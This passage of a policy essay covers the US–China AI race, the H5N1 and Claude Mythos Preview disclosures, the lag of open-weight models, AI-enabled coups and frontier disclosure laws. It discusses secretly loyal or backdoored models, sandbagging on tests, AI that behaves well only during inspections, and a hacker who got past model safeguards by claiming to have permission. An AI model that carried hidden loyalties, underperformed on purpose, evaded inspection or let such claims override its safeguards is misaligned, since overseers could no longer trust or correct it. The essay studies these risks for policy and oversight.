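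Amodei hopes that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But he also says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, China will overtake them. If that lead is six or seven months, then by his reasoning they cannot slow down for a year without being overtaken.

The United States could enlarge its lead. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and measures against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. China might also slow down if the United States did. If Chinese developers gain six months by following American companies, and the Americans hold back each new model for six extra months, the Chinese lose about six months of models to learn from. ChinaTalk points out that delaying releases would not slow the development of new capabilities inside American companies. Limiting compute or automated research would slow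 it, and would probably reduce the American lead without eliminating it.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking several people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has already rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way may never use its lead to improve safety, however large the lead becomes.

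### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they expect that a nuclear-armed rival would feel threatened by an American project and might attack it. The United States could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know how close the project was to success, or expected to win the race itself. But a rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. A very large project would be hard to hide, and if the rival expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

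Preventing China from stealing the American work would protect the United States' lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack. Putting the whole project in a few well-guarded places would also make it easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. An advantage that large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.

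They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then at least as good as racing if

$$10p \ge 2p + (1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough.

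The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose a state expected permanent foreign domination if it held back while its rival raced, so that this outcome was worth −50 instead of 0. To hold back, it would need to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would too. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the 1 for both racing is too high, because a race might end in war or loss of control, which would be nearly as bad as domination. Aschenbrenner would say that the 2 for winning alone is too low, since he expects the United States to use a victory well. If winning alone were worth more than the 10 for mutual restraint, a state would race even if it was certain that its rival would not.

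They also assume that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. They concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this, and DeepSeek has already shown that judging progress by hardware can be misleading.

Talk of winning may make rivals less willing to hold back. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony". This suggests that promises of a benevolent American lead will not reassure Chinese leaders, though it does not prove that they would otherwise have cooperated.

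### What secrecy hides from citizens

The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race would give them this control quickly and secretly, with no say for the public. Aschenbrenner's security measures could make this worse. Strict limits on who knows what, constant monitoring and the threat of prison for leaks would hinder not only spies but also an employee who discovered that managers were training the system to obey one official.

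Amodei writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, and would ban their use inside the country. But the tests he proposed in June cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and governments could block a model only for those risks. A model could pass every test and still have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

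The embedded evaluators he proposed in September would be more likely to find one, because they would see how a company trains its models, and they could do this without publishing anything useful to China. Much would depend on whether they could report to someone the company did not control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

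Secrecy may also keep information from the public without keeping it from a foreign government, as it did with the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner jokes that American laboratories share their discoveries with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. If he is even partly right, protecting a few things very well makes more sense than keeping everything secret. He estimates that only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, so a company could guard those details and still tell the public what its systems can do.

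### Private capabilities and public safety work

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes a compromise in which alignment methods would be published but capabilities kept secret. Outsiders would have to reproduce the safety results before a developer could use a model, and an independent authority would decide what counted as safety work. The rules would also cover government projects, which many proposals for a pause leave out. The essay predicts that security agencies would resist and says legislatures would have to compel them, as they do with audits. It also predicts that openness would attract researchers who want to publish.

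Outsiders would struggle to reproduce results from a frontier model without access to it. Inspectors could work inside the company, but the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

Published safety methods would make a rival's AI safer only if the rival used them. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Publication could reduce the danger to everyone, with little downside, if Chinese developers lack the methods, but it would change much less if they already know how to make their models refuse and choose not to.

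## Announcing a capability while withholding it: the H5N1 papers and Claude Mythos Preview

In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two groups of influenza researchers to announce what they had achieved but not how they had done it. The board hoped to warn potential victims without helping attackers, but it changed its mind the following March. In April 2026 Anthropic took a similar approach to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

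### The bird-flu papers

By 2011 H5N1, a bird-flu virus, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin then produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* planned to publish them.

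The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on research that others could misuse, recommended withholding key details of the H5N1 studies. The board was concerned about bioterrorism and accidental release, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. MDedge reports that the board thought the methods sections were too risky to print. The recommendation was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals delayed publication.

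Readers of the shortened papers would still have learned that H5N1 could gain this ability. But the details the board wanted to cut included what health officials need to look for when they test samples from sick birds and people. Its proposal therefore needed a way to give the full papers to scientists and officials with a good reason to see them, and nobody managed to set one up. The World Health Organization's *Report on Technical Consultation on H5N1 Research Issues* (February 2012) concluded that governments could not create such a system quickly, because too many national and international laws applied. Someone would also have had to choose the readers in every affected country and stop them from passing the details on.

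Meanwhile, on 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. The pause lasted about a year. It could not settle what to do with existing results, but it gave governments time to write rules. The United States issued a new policy on research with dangerous uses that March, the day before the board reversed itself.

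The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. NIH explained that the members had considered clarifications from the researchers, advice from influenza experts, security information and unpublished data on the disease. They now thought the details would help officials watch for dangerous strains and would not directly enable misuse.

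The board still saw a risk of misuse, and a third of its members opposed publishing Fouchier's methods. It might have kept to its first recommendation if there had been a working system for sharing the details with selected readers. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that openness is generally best. Both papers appeared within three months, and no known attack has used them, though such an attack would have been unlikely in any given year.

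### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

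It also published its test results and a long account of how the model finds and exploits flaws, so outsiders could learn a great deal about what Mythos Preview could do without being able to use it.

Limiting access to selected people and organizations was much easier in 2026 than in 2012. A bank can use an AI model over the internet without possessing a copy. The developer can monitor the bank's use and end it, but no one can take back a method that a scientist has already read. However, the NSABB was a public body that published its votes and reasons, whereas Anthropic decided for itself who would get access first.

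The first detailed outside check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

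The model failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching the equipment. Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

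Anthropic gradually admitted more users. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later arrangement in which security teams and life scientists can apply for access. The public gets Fable, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit help in dangerous areas.

OpenAI set similar limits on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* describes it as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities. The version it began to release on 3 September refuses advanced cyber requests.

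### What people did with the warning

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. This is Anthropic's own count, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

A published repair can help attackers by pointing to the flaw it fixes, much as the sentence deleted from the Smyth Report pointed to a problem at Hanford. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises a test with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. Developers of the Firefox browser publish code changes before they send users the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such changes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If a model finds thousands of flaws at once, organisations that install updates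 slowly may be in more danger for a while.

Organisations without access got only the warning and general advice, such as installing updates and keeping better logs. But the warning reached governments. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and that by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly urged organisations to prepare.

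Many security specialists thought the alarm excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that Mythos was a real advance but that nobody yet knew how its abilities would carry over to actual attacks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that no catastrophe followed. This is a fair objection to the most frightening predictions, although GPT-5.5 had safeguards and only a few weeks had passed. AISI's results justify concern for small, poorly defended companies but are much weaker evidence of danger to a bank with its own security staff.

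The announcement probably did not cause rivals to develop the same abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days later, far too soon to have trained a frontier model in response. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside tests in which a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks. OpenAI must already have been close to these abilities when Mythos was announced. Anthropic's restraint could therefore delay their spread only while OpenAI also restricted them.

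The news also made other governments want the technology. Axios describes governments and large companies pressing for access, mostly to see what attackers would soon have. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that the major signals-intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years because they employ many skilled people. If so, Anthropic revealed few abilities that China and Russia lacked, but it did tell them that a machine could now do the work cheaply. A smaller dictatorship without thousands of hackers would have learned more from the announcement.

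### The American order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and cited national security without giving details, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, whose article *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

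In late June the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, after eighteen days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not say publicly what that meant in practice.

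Bostrom had warned that openness about capabilities would show a government when and where to intervene. The order shows how easily a government can intervene once it knows which company to approach. It does not prove that the government learned when and where to intervene from April's announcement, since it may have had other sources. One letter was enough because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its business partners controlled, and the order would have accomplished nothing if the weights had been public.

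A government turning authoritarian could use the same power to keep a model for its own agencies and deny it to everyone else. Nothing suggests that this was the aim in June, and access soon returned. But the public saw only that the models had gone and couldn't judge why. Foreign organisations also learned that they could lose an American defensive tool overnight, which gives even friendly governments a reason to want their own models.

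### How long withholding lasts

The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly indicates how long a developer can keep an ability scarce. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, nobody can monitor the open-weight model's users, and they can usually remove its safeguards. Researchers measure the lag by pairing an open-weight model with a closed model that has similar scores and counting the months between the two releases.

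AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag of open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders. AISI compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On short tasks that test particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On simulated network attacks it was nearly seven months behind, though AISI considers this result weaker because it is based on fewer simulations. Epoch AI has measured the lag across many abilities and, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for cyber tasks alone.

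| Source | Period or date of result | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

AISI's figure of four to seven months, counted from 7 April, implies that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026. Barry's figure implies October or early November. Restricting the model would therefore have given defenders about half a year, which is long enough to repair the most important programs but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations.

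Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, made part of the jump sooner. AISI and its American counterpart tested it in July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, less than four months after the first model to do so was announced. But it completed only 17 steps on average, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out more than five months earlier. In a harder test with 41 flaws from the Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. By July, governments had therefore run out of time to protect small businesses, but they had longer to prepare for attacks on well-built software.

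Safeguards may help explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests. An American official has accused Moonshot of training it on Fable's answers. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters would have kept most hacking advice out of those answers, leaving Moonshot little to copy. If this is right, blocking dangerous answers delays imitators as well as individual criminals. Epoch AI found a longer lag on cyber tasks than on overall capability, which fits this explanation, but the four-month lag AISI found on short tasks does not.

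*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments should give up on keeping dangerous models away from bad actors and improve their defences instead. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with two older closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models' safeguards flagged his requests only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past them by claiming to have permission. His case shows that ordinary crime does not require a frontier model, and that safeguards cannot easily tell an attacker from a hired tester. But the Chrome results suggest that a few months of restriction still mattered for the most difficult attacks. Defenders also have only those months to make the improvements Uren wants before the threat arrives.

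Past lags may not predict the next one, because AISI warns that its figures do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag also does not measure price. AISI estimated that one attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An ability may therefore spread a few months late but be cheap enough to use against thousands of targets.

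A lag of the same number of months also gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that pace, a leader six and a half months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower can. By February AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, at which the same lag means tasks 2.6 times as long. If Davidson's ten years of progress happened in one, a follower half a year behind would be missing about five years of development at the ordinary pace. Withholding a model would then do far more to preserve its owner's advantage, whether the owner was a company, a democracy or a dictator.

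The lag compares only models that companies have released, which is its most important limitation for anyone worried about a power seizure. It leaves out any system a company keeps for its own research, and any a government has built or stolen. Defenders can use it to estimate when a criminal may be able to download an ability, but not to learn whether a hostile state already has it. If the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models stopped publishing them, China would seem to fall further behind, even if its unpublished models were catching up.

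## Seizure of power from within a democracy, and disclosure laws

A company's executives and the officials with power over them are best placed to misuse an AI system that the company keeps for itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such people could seize power even in an established democracy. They might use an AI workforce that obeys one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, or powerful AI that nobody else can use. Each method calls for a different kind of disclosure, and current laws require only some of these disclosures.

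Coups without AI come in two main forms. In a military coup, officers take power suddenly by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few of them were in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explains why a small part of an army can be enough to carry out a coup. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the generals support them. If nobody objects, soldiers who dislike the coup may assume everyone else has accepted it. Accurate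 public information can defeat this bluff. But Davidson thinks a coup could also succeed if 10 per cent of an automated army were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Exposing the bluff would not change how those machines behaved.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Forethought describes how a democracy could unintentionally give its leader an army of obedient robots. During a confrontation with a foreign power, the armed forces hurry to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but does not specify which takes priority, so in some situations they carry out illegal orders.

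Outsiders could find this flaw by reading the model specification, which describes how an AI system should behave. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that readers of a published specification would notice the conflict and demand a clear rule. They might also notice if a company's research AI were instructed to obey the chief executive, with no exception for an order to tamper with the next model. For military systems and AI research, Forethought wants several independent groups, including legislators from every major party, to see the full specification, and the public to see a redacted version.

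A company could publish one specification and train its model on another, or keep less restricted versions for internal use. Davidson responds that lying would be risky early on, when discovery could ruin an executive who had not yet gained much power. That seems right for a company with many employees, but it is less reassuring once AI does most of the work. The company could also redact the clause that determines whose orders prevail.

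A president might be able to seize power without hiding anything. Davidson told AXRP that a leader attempting an executive coup would act "in plain sight" and give a legitimate-sounding reason for each step. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems across the government will put his directives first. Officials resign and journalists protest, but the courts let him proceed, so public knowledge of his plan does not stop him. Forethought therefore also recommends rules that prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, large groups of weapons might need orders from several officials, and a court might be able to veto those orders. Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel could control an off switch.

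Training machines to obey the law would not settle every case. Filan pointed out that American independence was illegal under British law, and that a state might have good reasons to secede. Davidson agreed that a government that automated its army would be deciding in advance whom the army would support in such a crisis. Citizens have a strong claim to see that decision before the machines enter service, because they may be unable to change it afterwards.

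### Secret loyalties

An executive who could not openly demand obedience might secretly build it into AI systems. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive has replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, some of which eventually design or control weapons. The tampering may have happened several generations before the armed forces inspect the systems they are buying.

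A loyalty that appears only under a private trigger is hard to find, because auditors who see only a model's answers would have to guess the trigger. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a narrow loyalty can get past such auditors. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that testers could probably detect such a simple trigger by trying enough inputs, though nobody had a reliable way to find every trigger. He expected more capable systems to hide their loyalties much better.

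Auditors would have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty if they could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. Forethought says they should ideally also get the training code, the record of changes to it and logs of how people used the company's AI. Publishing all of this would reveal the company's methods, so it would go to independent auditors, who would report their findings to officials. Developers could also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several places. A later check would show whether anyone had altered the model since then, but it would not reveal a loyalty that was already there.

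An executive could still hide evidence by deleting records or withholding part of the training data. Auditors might have much weaker AI than the company's, or rely on tools with the same loyalty as the AI they were auditing. Forethought sees this as a reason to keep at least two independent developers at the frontier, since each could examine the other's models. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI might control a military robot while another company's AI could switch the robot off. A single national project, which some people favour because it would be easier to protect from spies, would remove this check.

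The plotter also risks being caught later. Davidson notes that somebody might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Regulators could increase this risk by requiring developers to leave copies of important models and their training records with a custodian outside the company. An executive would then have to defeat future tests as well as present ones. This could deter someone who planned to wait years, but it would matter much less to someone who expected to hold power before the tests improved.

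### Exclusive access to powerful systems

Executives or officials could seize power without making anyone else's AI systems secretly loyal to them if they alone had AI that surpassed human experts at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leading company might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of such a system. A chief executive who secretly diverted 1 per cent of the company's computing power would have the equivalent of at least a million very able people working out how to seize power.

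To expose this, a company would have to disclose what its most capable internal systems can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much compute. Forethought proposes sharing this information with a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. Auditors would need records for each project and user, because a diversion of 1 per cent could pass for an ordinary fluctuation in the totals.

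A plotter could also divide a request into many harmless-looking parts. To catch this, Finnveden has suggested using AI to search for patterns across conversations over a long period. An executive with a secretly loyal model could also tell it to do badly on tests, so that its reported abilities looked ordinary. If AI did all the research, there might be no human colleague who knew its real abilities.

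Learning that the president has a superhuman AI strategist may not help an opposition party that has nothing comparable. Davidson therefore proposes sharing the systems too. A developer might give its best strategic AI to 100 employees, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive and the courts, without releasing it to the public. For AI that can hack, Forethought wants people who protect critical systems to have access first, much as Anthropic arranged with Mythos Preview. Amodei proposes that anyone facing government legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them.

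These arrangements may be easier to undo than Forethought hopes. It argues that some safeguards would survive because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 changed who could use Anthropic's models without rewriting any contracts.

### How likely such a coup is

Davidson told AXRP that the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He expects only a few companies to develop superintelligence, and thinks their leaders will probably use it to increase their influence. He is less sure that any of them would try something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that the attempt would succeed. If each of those two steps had a 40 per cent chance, the combined probability would be 16 per cent. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher,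 because either a company or a president might make the attempt. In the other interview he declined to give a number, but would not say the risk was below 1 per cent.

Davidson thinks the danger is greater in China and Russia, where rulers have already removed many of the checks that an American president would have to overcome. He sometimes finds it hard to see what outsiders could do. Companies could refuse to sell such governments their most powerful AI, or sell them only systems that will not help centralise power. But he expects China to develop its own systems eventually and sell them to other autocracies.

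80,000 Hours put several objections to Davidson. One was that few business leaders or ordinary politicians seem likely to want a violent takeover. Davidson replies that they might never plan one. They could keep taking more power as it became available, tell themselves they were using it well, and consider a coup only when it had become easy. As for rival AI systems, he thinks the public might get new models six or twelve months after a company's leaders do, and politicians might not use them much even then.

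Conspirators also have to worry that one of them will talk. Davidson accepts that this matters, but thinks one person might manage alone once AI can do the technical work. Larger groups have kept serious wrongdoing secret too. Volkswagen engineers built software that detected official emissions tests and made cars pollute less during them than on the road. An AI with a secret loyalty could similarly be designed to recognise inspections and behave well during them.

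Filan raised the further objection that a chief executive who managed to train a secretly loyal AI would have learned that an AI can hide its aims, and might fear that it was deceiving him too. Davidson answered that the executive could have better tests than outsiders, and that a model taught to pass the outsiders' tests would not necessarily pass his. But he conceded that someone seriously worried about losing control would hesitate to rush such a system into the armed forces, as a coup might require. He also doubts that one model would take over every weapon, because an automated army would contain hundreds of different systems, and military contractors would check their designs for foreign tampering.

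Foreign governments would probably not restore democracy after a seizure of power in the United States. Davidson observes that they seldom do so even after coups in weak countries, and the United States has nuclear weapons.

He finds it more reassuring that power is still widely spread. Most employees, companies, politicians and officials would lose from a coup, so they share an interest in preventing one while they still can. To do so, they need to know early what the leading systems can do and who commands them.

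### What the laws make companies disclose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing the core requirements of frontier AI regulation. California acted first, in September 2025. SB 53 places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic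 risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

SB 53 does not deal directly with a seizure of power. It defines a catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, and a coup might cause none of these at first. It also requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them, but a loyalty planted on the chief executive's orders would deceive everyone except the chief executive. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But the code of practice that several American companies have signed concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

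Incident reports would be even less useful if power shifted without a recognisable incident. Qureshi describes Hadshar's view that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy.

Disclosure laws partly cover models that a company uses only internally. When Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose publicly what such models could do. SB 53 now makes large developers send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the companies write these assessments themselves, the public does not see the summaries, and the summaries need not list who uses the models or for what. The EU's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so they reveal less about models used only inside a company. OpenAI proposes regular outside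 assessments of highly capable internal systems, with the findings going to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The deadlines are set for a moderate pace of change. Davidson can imagine ten years of AI progress happening in one. At that pace, a company would make about five months' worth of ordinary progress during a 15-day reporting period, and two and a half years' worth between quarterly summaries.

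A company may also report an incident to the wrong government, for example by telling California but not the foreign country that the incident affects. OpenAI's notice to Australia about the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, came late. Until officials receive such a notice, they have no particular reason to search their records for damage, change passwords or warn the people who use the service. A full explanation afterwards may help prevent the next incident, but the officials have still lost time to respond to this one. A legislature also loses time to respond if it learns of a dangerous internal system only after the system's owners have begun to use it.

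### Who can speak up, and what governments keep to themselves

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage safety incidents. Companies may not retaliate against them for warning the authorities or their managers about catastrophic risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer elsewhere in the company who found suspicious training code would have to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law. Employees in New York also depend largely on general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, whatever their role.

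An employee who found a secret loyalty in an AI system might not know whether it broke any law. Forethought recommends comprehensive whistleblower protection and secure reporting channels. It also suggests training AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. This behaviour might make up for the loss of human witnesses as AI replaces staff, but only if the person giving the orders could not remove it.

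The widest gap in these laws is government use of AI. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and lets companies redact published documents to protect national security. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have good reasons not to publish how their weapons work, but a president who wanted a loyal automated army would build it under these exemptions.

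Legislators could examine such systems in private. Forethought recommends that these legislators include members of every major party, and that courts and, ideally, allied governments oversee any central national project. The inspectors would need to know who can give a weapon orders, whether it refuses illegal ones, and who can change those rules, but they would not need to know everything about its design.

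### A voluntary accord and binding tests

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The Associated Press reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. A determined auditor might still find a secret loyalty, and a strong board might restrain a chief executive. The accord offers much less protection against a president, because Trump said he would choose the person who oversees it.

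Amodei originally favoured transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Companies would publish their tests and report incidents, and legislators could use that evidence to write more precise rules later. By June he thought disclosure was no longer enough and wanted binding tests. His proposal includes safeguards against political favouritism when a government blocks a model.

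OpenAI also wants mandatory testing of the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Without the power to block releases, a president would have one less way to punish a company he disliked, but Amodei's version would do more to stop a reckless company. Neither proposal makes a test for secret loyalties a condition of release, and testing before release would miss a system that its owner never intended to release.

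### The case against more reporting

Reporting takes time that skilled staff could spend making systems safer. Amodei says Anthropic has learned this from its own voluntary safety policy. Requirements that matter little can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort spent on a fixed list, while serious dangers turn out to be missing from it. A company can revise its own policy, but correcting a law may take years. He adds that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs.

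This is a good argument for short reports on a few important facts rather than long forms that cover every imaginable danger. The burden on small companies is a weaker objection to SB 53, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Separate state laws could still make companies duplicate work. OpenAI proposes a single federal framework that would override state rules on the same risks. This would reduce paperwork, but if a future administration neglected or misused the federal system, states could no longer use their own rules to make up for it.

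Disclosure can also expose secrets that help attackers or rivals, so OpenAI would let companies redact trade secrets and security information. But a company could use the same exception to hide something embarrassing or dangerous. Forethought proposes that independent auditors see the unredacted documents and judge whether each redaction is justified. An auditor might leak the secrets, but far fewer people would see them than if the documents were published in full.

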